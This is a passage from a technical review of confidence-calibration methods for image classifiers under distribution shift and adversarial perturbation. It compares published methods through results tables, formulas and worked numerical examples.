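Tomani and colleagues tested the calibrators on 28 types of perturbation not used in fitting. They applied nine geometric changes, such as rotating, shearing and zooming, to the test images for four CIFAR-10 networks, and 19 types of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, to those for seven ImageNet networks. For each type, they perturbed the images at ten strengths and computed a single ECE across all ten. The table gives the mean ECE over types for six of the eleven networks, with each calibrator fitted to either clean or noisy images.

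| Data and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling, clean | Temperature scaling, noisy | Isotonic regression, clean | Isotonic regression, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
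| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetv2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

Tomani and colleagues tried five calibrators on each network, and the noise lowered the mean ECE in 51 of the 55 combinations. The clearest exception is temperature scaling on the ImageNet version of VGG19, where the ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.093, which is worse than with no calibration. That network was only mildly miscalibrated to begin with. The noise may have made it more overconfident than the test corruptions did, which would make the fitted temperature too high.

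The noise also improved all the calibrators for a ResNet50 on the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. This is better evidence for the method than the results on the ImageNet corruptions, because several of those corruptions are kinds of pixel noise.

These gains are in calibration only. The Brier score, which also reflects how well the classifier's scores separate inputs, improved less consistently than the ECE. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.603 to 0.565 when noisy images replaced clean ones in temperature scaling, but for ResNet50 on ImageNet it rose from 0.644 to 0.646.

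### The cost on clean data

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, object that the method's scores on unshifted data are worse calibrated than the raw scores. Tomani and colleagues had already reported much of this. On clean ImageNet images, the versions based on temperature scaling were about as badly calibrated as the raw network, but isotonic regression fitted to noisy images was about as good as the standard calibrators. The objection therefore holds for temperature scaling but not for every version of the method.

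An invented two-class example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose half the pooled set consists of mildly perturbed images with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 95%, and the other half of heavily perturbed images with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 50%. Isotonic regression can map 0.95 to 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.50. Temperature scaling has to use the same temperature for both halves. The best value is about 2.3, which gives confidences of 0.78 and 0.72, so the first half becomes underconfident by 17 points and the second is still overconfident by 22.

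If both confidences fall into the same bin, the ECE barely reflects this. The bin's average confidence is 75% and its average accuracy is 72.5%, a gap of only 2.5 points. Pooling ten strengths into one ECE, as Tomani and colleagues do for their main results, allows the same cancellation. Their separate results for each strength are more informative and do show the harm on clean images. The pooled test set also resembles the pooled fitting set, since both run from no damage to severe damage in ten steps. Someone whose data are mostly clean would weigh the results differently.

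Isotonic regression can change the predicted class, which reduced accuracy substantially when the calibration set was small. It also works only if shifted images tend to get lower confidence than clean ones. If the heavily perturbed images in the example had also scored 0.95, isotonic regression would have given both halves a confidence of 0.725.

### Adding unrelated images instead

Kim and Kwon give each input its own temperature, rather than one compromise temperature for all, using information that the softmax discards. Adding 4 to each of the logits (4, 2, 0) gives (8, 6, 4), which leaves the softmax scores unchanged but raises the logarithm of the summed exponentials from 4.14 to 8.14. The negative of this logarithm is the free energy, $F(x)$, which tends to be lower for familiar inputs and for correct predictions.

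To fit the method, they first find an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on clean data. They then add some unrelated images, such as 100 photographs of house numbers to 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, and count every prediction on them as wrong. One Gaussian curve, $P_{\text{right}}$, describes the free energies of correct predictions, and another, $P_{\text{wrong}}$, those of wrong ones. The temperature for an input is

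$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F(x))$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ minimise the squared error of the scores. An input whose free energy is typical of errors therefore gets a higher temperature and a lower confidence. Averaged over clean images and five strengths of corruption, the ECE of a VGG19 on CIFAR-10 was 0.162 without calibration, 0.106 with temperature scaling and 0.058 with this method. On ImageNet the gain was much smaller, from 0.055 with temperature scaling to 0.049 for a DenseNet201.

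In this comparison, only the new method had access to the unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues considered that unfair and gave the same kind of images to the other calibrators in their benchmark of natural shifts. With the same access, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based scaling, and they found no significant differences between calibrators. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra images.

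Photographs of textures help to calibrate a classifier of chest X-rays because a texture belongs to none of the classes, so every confident prediction on one is a mistake. Including these mistakes should lower the fitted confidences, as noise does. There is only about one texture for every ten ordinary images, whereas about half of Tomani and colleagues' pooled set can be errors. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test the noise method, though they note that random changes to images can help only to the extent that they capture the shift that occurs.

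Their advice is different for ensembles. With ensembles of three networks, adding textures often worsened calibration under shift, and worsened it even more on unshifted data. A plausible reason is that averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so the textures push it too low. Under shift, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network and then averaging the scores worked best. Calibrating after averaging worked better on unshifted data. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

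### A temperature that depends on the confidence

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use neither noise nor unrelated images. Their method, QaTS, first finds the input's quantile $q(x)$, the share of clean calibration examples whose confidence is no higher than this input's. The temperature is then

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b$$

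with positive $a$ and $b$ chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, for example, an input at the 90th percentile of confidence gets a temperature of 1.2, and one at the 10th percentile gets 2.8. Predictions that were already hesitant lose the most confidence.

They tested it with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR-100 test images. They fitted temperature scaling and QaTS on clean images only, but energy-based scaling also had access to samples from the shifted data.

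| Test images | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Energy-based scaling | QaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, strength 1 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| Corrupted, strength 3 | 0.226 | 0.199 | 0.094 | 0.054 |
| Corrupted, strength 5 | 0.330 | 0.293 | 0.156 | 0.099 |

QaTS also reduced the ECE on clean images, from 0.108 to 0.023, whereas temperature scaling fitted to noisy images worsened calibration on clean data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe energy-based scaling as needing samples from each new domain, but Kim and Kwon's version needs only a fixed set of unrelated images.

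The comparison with temperature scaling probably makes the new method look better than it is. Temperature scaling only reduced the ECE on clean images from 0.108 to 0.094 here, whereas Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 on CIFAR-100 with another network. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 0.412 to 0.133 for a DenseNet, a reduction of about two thirds, compared with about a ninth in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment. QaTS's ECE also differed widely between corruptions, which its averages don't show. At the highest strength, it was 0.031 for changed brightness and 0.203 for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

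QaTS looks up each new confidence in the fixed distribution from the clean calibration set, so a shift that lowers the confidences also lowers their quantiles. This drop probably explains the robustness, because it automatically raises the temperature on shifted inputs. Chakraborty and colleagues instead credit the stability of ranks, which would indeed stay the same when a shift rescales all the logits if the method ranked the new inputs among themselves. Relying on lower confidences also limits the method. If a shift or an attacker produces wrong predictions at a confidence of 0.99, QaTS treats them like any other confident predictions.

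More flexible versions did no better. Replacing the straight line with a line made of ten segments left the ECE on clean CIFAR-100 almost unchanged and raised the ECE at the highest corruption strength from 0.099 to 0.106.

### Changing the training

Changing the training loss can also improve calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues compared several losses and found that, without a calibrator, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks. Neither technique alone was as consistent. Label smoothing takes a small share of the true class's target of 1 and spreads it evenly over all classes, including the true one. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the true class gets 0.955 and each other class gets 0.005. Entropy regularisation adds a term to the loss that rewards spread-out scores. After a calibrator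 was fitted, however, no loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, so anyone who can fit a calibrator has little reason to change the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also change the training images. They observe that shifts often alter fine detail, such as noise and texture, which networks use as a shortcut. Their method therefore removes fine detail from a random share of the training images, much as JPEG compression does. On its own, this led to the same trade-off as adding noise to the calibration set. The ECE was 0.098 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but 0.115 on clean ones, because the network had become underconfident.

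To prevent this, they compute two gradients at every training step. One, $g$, is for the main loss on all the images, and the other, $c$, is for a smooth approximation of the ECE on the unfiltered ones. If the two conflict, so that $g \cdot c < 0$, they remove the conflicting part of $g$:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\, c$$

The result is perpendicular to $c$, so a small step along it leaves the calibration loss on the unfiltered images unchanged to first order. With this correction, the ECE was 0.007 on clean images and 0.068 on corrupted ones. Accuracy stayed about the same as with filtering alone, at 95% and 75%. However, on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set of 200 classes, training on blends of pairs of images (mixup) had a slightly lower ECE than this method, 0.118 compared with 0.124.

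In the same experiments, temperature scaling was unpredictable under shift. For networks trained with cross-entropy, it cut the ECE from 0.419 to 0.057 on satellite images with a natural shift but raised it from 0.258 to 0.362 on corrupted Tiny ImageNet.

### When the network starts out underconfident

Most of these methods assume that networks are overconfident and become more so under shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on clean ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy in both older and newer networks. This adds to the older networks' overconfidence, but in the newer ones it first cancels the underconfidence, so their ECE falls as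 the images get worse.

Fitting a calibrator on clean images corrects a network's underconfidence on them, but can make it more overconfident on shifted images. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 86% on clean images, and a confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 60% on shifted ones. Raising 0.77 to 0.86 takes a temperature of about 0.67. On the shifted images, the same temperature raises the confidence from 0.62 to 0.68, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from two points to eight. Forbidding temperatures below 1 would prevent this but leave the scores on clean images uncorrected.

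Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016. For EVA, it increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest corruption strength and by 0.034 at the highest, and the other three calibrators also did harm at those strengths. Calibration still helped ConvNeXt on a fresh sample of ImageNet-like photographs, but it did harm on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because an older network misclassifies them. Even after this harm, the recent networks had a lower ECE than the older ones. Hekler and colleagues fitted every calibrator to clean images, so their results don't show whether fitting to noisy or unrelated images would have prevented the harm.

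The pattern doesn't extend to all kinds of images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error again rose with classification error, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on large amounts of similar data.

Pretraining on similar data does not guarantee good calibration on perturbed images either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, by training small classifiers on top of them for satellite and aerial images. Encoders pretrained on such images were about as well calibrated on clean images as those pretrained on ordinary photographs, but became more overconfident than them under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On two datasets where all encoders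 received the same colour channels, moderate cloud raised the average ECE from 0.023 to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and from 0.024 to 0.25 for the others.

The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 at the middle strength.

Neither temperature scaling fitted to 400 clean images nor ensembles could counteract the decline. However, each ensemble consisted of five small classifiers that shared one encoder, and so probably many of its errors, which made it much weaker than the ensembles of Ovadia and colleagues. A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many possible decision functions, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but confidence stayed so high that a rule for withholding uncertain predictions let nearly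 all predictions through.

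## Fitting separate calibrators to easy and hard data

A temperature fitted to clean images doesn't adjust to later inputs, and it left Lehmann and colleagues' satellite encoders with an average ECE of about 0.40 under medium-strength cloud. In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) propose choosing the calibrator using the new inputs but not their labels. They fit one calibrator to ordinary data and another to data the network mostly gets wrong, then blend the two according to how hard the new inputs seem to be.

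### Why the share of errors matters

Zou and colleagues define a dataset's difficulty for a given network as the number of misclassified examples divided by the number of correctly classified ones. For a ResNet-152 on their ImageNet calibration set, the difficulty is 0.2723, corresponding to 79% accuracy. The negative log-likelihood was close to zero for correct predictions and much higher for errors, so the two groups have opposite effects on the fitted calibrator.

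Suppose a two-class network outputs logits of 2 for the predicted class and 0 for the other on every input, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Each correct prediction then has a log loss of 0.13, and each error has a log loss of 2.13. Raising the temperature lowers the loss on errors and raises it on correct predictions. If 79% of the predictions are correct, the total loss is lowest at a temperature of 1.5, which reduces the confidence to 0.79. If 60% are correct, the best temperature is 4.9.

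To test this on real data, Zou and colleagues built sets of different difficulty from images in the ResNet-152's calibration set. They fitted temperature scaling and a spline calibrator (a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy) to each set, then measured ECE on ordinary ImageNet images. Both calibrators did well when the set's difficulty was near 0.2723 and worse when it was far from that value. Shifted data usually contain more errors than the calibration set, so Zou and colleagues argue that a calibrator fitted to clean data is fitted at the wrong difficulty.

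Removing correct examples at random amounts to label shift, with "correct" and "wrong" as the two labels. If a score of 0.9 is calibrated at a difficulty of 0.2723 and the difficulty rises to 1, the odds of being correct fall from 9 to 9 × 0.2723 = 2.45, and the calibrated score is 0.71. This calculation assumes that errors on the new data have the same range of logits as errors on the old data. The experiment satisfies this assumption because all its images come from one set, but a real shift may produce errors with higher confidence than the old ones.

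### The algorithm

The adaptive calibrator ensemble needs a labelled calibration set and a batch of unlabelled test inputs:

1. Keep the original calibration set as the easy set.
2. To make the hard set, keep all the misclassified examples and draw a random sample of the correct ones, so that errors outnumber correct predictions ten to one.
3. Fit the same kind of calibrator to each set.
4. Divide the network's average confidence on the test batch by its average confidence on the easy set. This ratio is the weight $\alpha$.
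5. For each test input, add $\alpha$ times the logits from the easy calibrator to $1-\alpha$ times the logits from the hard one.

For the ResNet-152, the easy set has 25,000 images and the hard set has 5,885, of which about 5,350 are errors. The hard set requires no new images or labels. With ten classes, Zou and colleagues use a ratio of nine errors to one correct prediction, as random guessing would produce. By the same reasoning, a two-class problem would need a ratio of at most one to one, because a higher ratio would require the calibrator to push the confidence below 0.5.

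For temperature scaling, the blend reduces to a single number. Zou and colleagues multiply the logits by their temperature instead of dividing by it, so a smaller value means lower confidence. Let $m_{\text{easy}}$ and $m_{\text{hard}}$ be the two fitted multipliers and $z$ the original logits. Then

$$\alpha\, m_{\text{easy}}\, z + (1-\alpha)\, m_{\text{hard}}\, z = \left[\alpha\, m_{\text{easy}} + (1-\alpha)\, m_{\text{hard}}\right] z$$

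The blended multiplier is the weighted average in brackets, and the temperature in the usual sense is one divided by it.

For example, multipliers of $m_{\text{easy}} = 0.8$ and $m_{\text{hard}} = 0.2$ correspond to temperatures of 1.25 and 5. If the average confidence is 0.80 on the easy set and 0.60 on the test batch, $\alpha$ is 0.75. The combined multiplier is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, a temperature of 1.54. An input with logits (4, 2, 0) gets a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.80 from the easy calibrator alone and 0.47 from the hard one.

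### Results on shifted and unshifted data

The table gives the ECE of the ResNet-152 on five test sets. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of ImageNet-like photographs, and the table includes the version closest to the original. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains the natural photographs chosen to fool an older network. "Blended" is the adaptive calibrator ensemble, and "noisy" is a calibrator fitted to images with added noise, as Tomani and colleagues propose.

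| Test set | Weight $\alpha$ | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling, blended | Spline | Spline, blended | Spline, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unshifted | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.082 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.92 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.054 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.64 | 0.158 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.080 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.71 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.069 | 0.029 |
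| ImageNet-A | 0.68 | 0.426 | 0.381 | 0.454 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

Blending did no harm on unshifted images, where the weight is almost 1 and the blended score is therefore close to the easy calibrator's. This is its main advantage over calibrating with noisy images, which did clearly better on ImageNet-R but made calibration much worse on ordinary photographs. Blending also improved the Brier score, which fell from 0.173 to 0.154 on sketches with temperature scaling and from 0.320 to 0.189 on ImageNet-A with the spline. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, a natural shift, blending lowered the ECE only from 0.048 to 0.040 with temperature scaling and hardly changed it with the spline.

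On corrupted ImageNet images, the effect of blending depended on the strength of the corruption. At the highest strength, blending lowered the ECE from 0.077 to 0.043 with temperature scaling and from 0.111 to 0.040 with the spline. At the lowest strength, it raised the ECE from 0.025 to 0.030 with temperature scaling and from 0.018 to 0.037 with the spline. Noisy images raised the ECE much more at this strength, to 0.093 with temperature scaling, which was worse than the uncalibrated network's 0.061.

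Zou and colleagues also tried using difficulty more directly. They estimated the error rate on the test data by adding the drop in average confidence to the known error rate on the easy set. In the example above, with an easy-set accuracy of 79%, the estimated error rate is 0.21 + 0.20 = 0.41, which corresponds to a difficulty of about 0.7. They then built a single calibration set with that difficulty. On the most strongly corrupted images, this gave an ECE of 0.130 on CIFAR-10 and 0.058 on ImageNet, compared with 0.126 and 0.048 for the adaptive calibrator ensemble. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from adapting to the average confidence, with either method.

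### Where the weight goes wrong

Zou and colleagues want $\alpha$ to approach 0 on severely shifted data, but their formula rarely gives such a low value. Suppose a network's confidence averages 0.9 on correct predictions and 0.6 on errors. Its overall average is then 0.84 at 79% accuracy and 0.63 at the hard set's 9% accuracy. Even a test batch exactly as difficult as the hard set would get a weight of 0.75, although it should use only the hard calibrator. This probably accounts for much of the error that remains on ImageNet-A, where the weight is 0.68. They acknowledge that their weight is further from the best one on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch than on easier sets, but searching for the best weight directly would require labels.

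The weight can also change under a shift that needs no correction. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged exactly when, among inputs with the same scores, the average true probability of each class stays the same. Suppose a calibrated two-class network has a confidence of 0.9 on 80% of its inputs and 0.6 on the rest, and a shift swaps the two shares. Accuracy falls from 84% to 66% and the difficulty rises from 0.19 to 0.52, but the scores are still calibrated. The weight drops to 0.66/0.84 = 0.79 anyway. With a hard multiplier of 0.2, blending then lowers the confidences to 0.86 and 0.58, which makes the network underconfident. Blending may have had the same effect on the weakly corrupted images.

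Dong and colleagues therefore look at each score level separately. Their method trains an extra output layer to estimate the class probabilities, and adds a penalty to the training loss when the average estimate at a given score differs between the old data and unlabelled new data. This is closer to what calibration requires, but it requires retraining and relies on the estimated probabilities remaining accurate on the new data.

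An attacker could also exploit the weight. Zou and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as a case in which confidence may describe a shift poorly, but they did not test any, so I am inferring the effect from the formula. Perturbations can produce wrong predictions with very high confidence. If enough of them raise the test batch's average confidence from 0.80 to 0.88, $\alpha$ becomes 1.1 and the hard calibrator gets a weight of −0.1. In the worked example, the multiplier rises from 0.80 to 0.86, so the method makes all the predictions more confident when more of them are wrong. Capping $\alpha$ at 1 would prevent that, but the scores would still get no correction. Someone could also submit many low-confidence inputs, which would lower the scores of everyone else's inputs in the batch.

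Zou and colleagues found that batches of at least 64 inputs gave about the same ECE as the full test set. But every input in a batch gets the same blend, so two inputs with the same logits get the same score, even if one is clean and the other attacked.

### A temperature from transformed copies

*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) sets a separate temperature for each input and needs no batch. The method is motivated by a flaw in negative log-likelihood, the usual loss for fitting calibrators. Suppose an image's true class has a logit of 1.9 and three wrong classes have 2.0, 0.1 and 0.05. The network predicts the wrong class, with a score of 0.46 against 0.41 for the true class. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 takes probability from the two unlikely classes and raises these scores to 0.54 and 0.44. The loss improves because the true class's score rose,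 but the network is now more confident in a wrong answer. Such narrow errors made up 2 to 8% of the ImageNet calibration set.

The proposed correctness-aware loss compares the confidence $\hat{c}_i$ with 1 if prediction $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \hat{c}_i - \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction } i \text{ is correct}] \right\rVert$$

On the narrow error above, this loss always favours a higher temperature. Its exact form matters more than the paper suggests. If a prediction has probability $q$ of being correct and is given confidence $c$, the expected absolute difference between confidence and correctness is $q(1-c) + (1-q)c$, which is linear in $c$. Minimising it pushes the confidence to 1 when $q$ is above 0.5 and to its lowest possible value when $q$ is below 0.5, so the resulting scores are not calibrated. Squaring the difference makes $c = q$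 the best choice, as with the Brier score. The paper uses absolute differences in part of its analysis and what it calls an $\ell_2$ distance in its experiments. If that means squared differences, the experiments avoid the problem.

A loss alone doesn't tell the calibrator which predictions are correct. For that, the correctness-aware calibrator relies on an observation about altered images: a network that gives the same answer after a harmless change is more likely to be right. It works as follows:

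1. Run the network on the image and note the four classes with the highest scores.
2. Make three copies of the image, one rotated, one in greyscale and one with altered colours, and run the network on each.
3. Collect the scores that each copy gives to those four classes, twelve numbers in all.
4. Feed these numbers to a very small neural network, trained with the correctness-aware loss on ordinary labelled images, which outputs a temperature.
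5. Divide the original logits by that temperature.

The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. But two photographs with the same logits, say (4, 2, 0), can now get different scores. If the first keeps its predicted class in all three copies and the second doesn't, the calibrator might use temperatures of 1 and 3, giving confidences of 0.87 and 0.56. The limit on score-only maps does not apply because the copies provide information about the input that its original scores don't contain.

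Its effect on ranking can be measured by the AUC for using confidence to separate correct predictions from errors. The table gives averages over ten networks, all calibrated on unshifted ImageNet images.

| Calibrator | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet-R | ECE, ObjectNet | ECE, ImageNet-A | AUC, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.140 | 0.312 | 0.394 | 0.881 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.091 | 0.063 | 0.197 | 0.292 | 0.883 |
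| Correctness-aware loss, original image only | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.221 | 0.321 | 0.869 |
| Cross-entropy, with copies | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.209 | 0.281 | 0.886 |
| Correctness-aware loss, with copies | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.103 | 0.207 | 0.902 |

The combination of loss and copies does much better than either part alone on the shifted sets, but worse than either on unshifted images, where a multi-class version of isotonic regression reached 0.024. The gain in ranking is modest. On ImageNet-A the AUC rose only from 0.619 to 0.637, so confidence still separates right from wrong answers poorly on the hardest images. The ImageNet-A results may be slightly inflated, because the number of classes read from each copy, four, was chosen on that test set.

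Better ranking and better calibration did not always go together. On wildlife photographs, the correctness-aware calibrator raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.905, but its ECE of 0.072 was worse than the 0.050 of isotonic regression. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, the ECE fell from 0.457 to 0.115, but the AUC rose only from 0.667 to 0.673. The paper's explanation is that the CIFAR-10 networks' predictions vary too little between copies to reveal the errors.

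Fitting the calibrator took 583 seconds, compared with 32 for temperature scaling. The reported inference time is 2.33 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.63 for temperature scaling, but the 2.33 figure probably excludes most of the time needed to run the classifier on three extra copies of each image. An attacker who knows about the copies could search for a perturbation that produces the same wrong answer on all of them. None of the paper's test sets contains perturbations aimed at the network, so the method's resistance to such an attack is unknown.

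### What later work found

*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between altered versions of an input directly as the confidence. It studies networks that keep updating themselves on unlabelled inputs while in use. Many of these updates reward confident predictions, and in one experiment on noisy CIFAR-10 images, such updates tripled the calibration error.

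Nam and colleagues alter an image's style inside the network rather than altering the image itself. They compute the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer's output, add random noise to these statistics, and let the rest of the network classify the result. If 17 of 20 versions get the same class as the original, the initial confidence is 0.85. On corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images, their method lowered the ECE by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional calibrators. When they disturbed the content of the features instead of the style, the calibration error was more than four times as high.

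The method is convenient because it uses no labels, but for the same reason an agreement of 85% need not mean an accuracy of 85%. A network whose predictions no longer depend on content can give the same prediction for every version and still be wrong. Nam and colleagues multiply the agreement by a further weight to lower the confidence in such cases.

*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) sorts individual inputs into easy and hard. It uses a separate set of held-out examples to flag each prediction as probably correct or probably incorrect, then calibrates the two groups differently. Whether this helps depends on how often the flags are right, a limitation it shares with the correctness-aware calibrator.

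Large benchmarks have not established how well such methods work. *CalArena* covers only calibrators that work from predicted probabilities, which excludes those based on transformed copies. Roschewitz and colleagues tested density-aware calibration, but neither of the two main methods discussed here. Density-aware calibration adjusts each input's temperature by its distance from familiar examples in the network's internal features. It improved calibration substantially on mammograms from a different scanner, made some calibrators worse on tissue slides with a different stain, and had little effect on many other tasks.

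## Training scores on examples that are easy to attack

The calibrators discussed so far correct a trained network's scores without changing the network. Two methods from around 2020 instead attack the network to find hard examples, use them during training, and don't correct the scores afterwards. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the attacks only to decide how confident the network should be on ordinary images. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) trains the network on the attacked images themselves.

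### Which inputs are the most overconfident

Qin and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction for each test image in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by perturbation size and compared confidence with accuracy in each group.

Confidence and accuracy both rose as images became harder to attack. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, generally by the most for the easily attacked images and by almost nothing for the hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set led to less overfitting. Scores for easily attacked images also varied the most when the researchers retrained the network from new random weights.

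Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because a group with 99% accuracy can be overconfident by at most one percentage point, while a group with 60% accuracy can be overconfident by up to 40. Easily attacked images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where networks make most of their mistakes, so their accuracy is lower and their overconfidence can be larger. The finding therefore doesn't show that vulnerability to attack causes overconfidence. Vulnerability is still useful for sorting training images, which confidence can't do because it is close to 100% on nearly all of them.

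The pattern may also differ in newer networks, such as those that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident on clean images.

### Softer labels for vulnerable images

Ordinary label smoothing softens all training labels by the same amount. Qin and colleagues' adaptive label smoothing gives each of the ten groups its own strength $\epsilon_r$. With $K$ classes, the label for an image in group $r$ is

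$$\tilde{p}_r = (1-\epsilon_r)\,p + \frac{\epsilon_r}{K}$$

where $p$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The training procedure sets the strengths automatically:

1. Train an ordinary network, attack it on every training and validation image, and sort each set into ten groups.
2. Start training a new network with unsoftened labels.
3. After each pass through the training data, measure the new network's confidence and accuracy in each validation group.
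4. In the matching training group, change the true class's label $t_r$ to $t_r - \alpha\,(\text{confidence}_r - \text{accuracy}_r)$, keeping it above $1/K$ and no higher than 1.
5. Set $\epsilon_r = (1-t_r)\,K/(K-1)$ and continue training.

Suppose a validation group on CIFAR-10 has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60. With the step size used there, $\alpha = 0.005$, the true class's label falls from 1 to 1 − 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.999. The smoothing strength becomes 0.0011, and each of the nine other classes gets 0.00011. Over the 200 passes of training, a constant gap of 0.20 would lower the label to 0.80. The gap should narrow as the labels soften, though, and the label stops changing once confidence equals accuracy.

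Nobody has to attack or sort the test images, so the network must learn to recognise from their content which ones resemble the vulnerable training images. Training this way changes the scores rather than just rescaling them, so it can also improve their ranking. Qin and colleagues tested whether a CIFAR-10 network could tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, and the AUC was 0.885 with their method and 0.832 with ordinary label smoothing.

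The table gives the ECE in per cent on corrupted images, averaged over types of corruption.

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing with a fixed strength | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive label smoothing, one group | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Adaptive label smoothing, ten groups | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 6.5 | 4.2 |
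| Ensemble of five, labels adapted to its average scores | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Sorting the images helped much more than adapting the strength. One network with ten groups was about as well calibrated as five ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. Adapting the labels for each network separately and then averaging gave worse results than the last row, 5.5 and 5.1, because averaging well-calibrated networks made them underconfident.

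This comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which did about as well as adaptive label smoothing on corrupted CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 14.0% against 14.2%. Repeating the attacks during training to keep the groups up to date lowered the ECE of adaptive label smoothing to 13.2%, but took much more computation. On clean CIFAR-100 images, adaptive label smoothing did clearly better than temperature scaling, with an ECE of 2.6% against 4.3%.

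These results concern calibration under natural shift and don't show whether the network resists attacks. Qin and colleagues trained it only on clean images and did not test how often it withstands an attack. Its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 was 52.2%, about the same as the 52.0% from ordinary training.

### Low confidence as a defence

Standard adversarial training perturbs training images within a limit $\epsilon$ and keeps their labels unchanged, so the network learns to be confident in the true class everywhere within that limit. Stutz and colleagues argue that this confidence does not carry over to larger perturbations or other kinds of attack. Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches the network to become less certain as the perturbation grows. Half of each training batch stays clean. For each image in the other half:

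1. Search within the limit for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives any wrong class the highest score.
2. Compute $\lambda = \left(1 - \min(1, \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty/\epsilon)\right)^{10}$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel.
3. Train the network towards the label $\lambda\,p + (1-\lambda)/K$.

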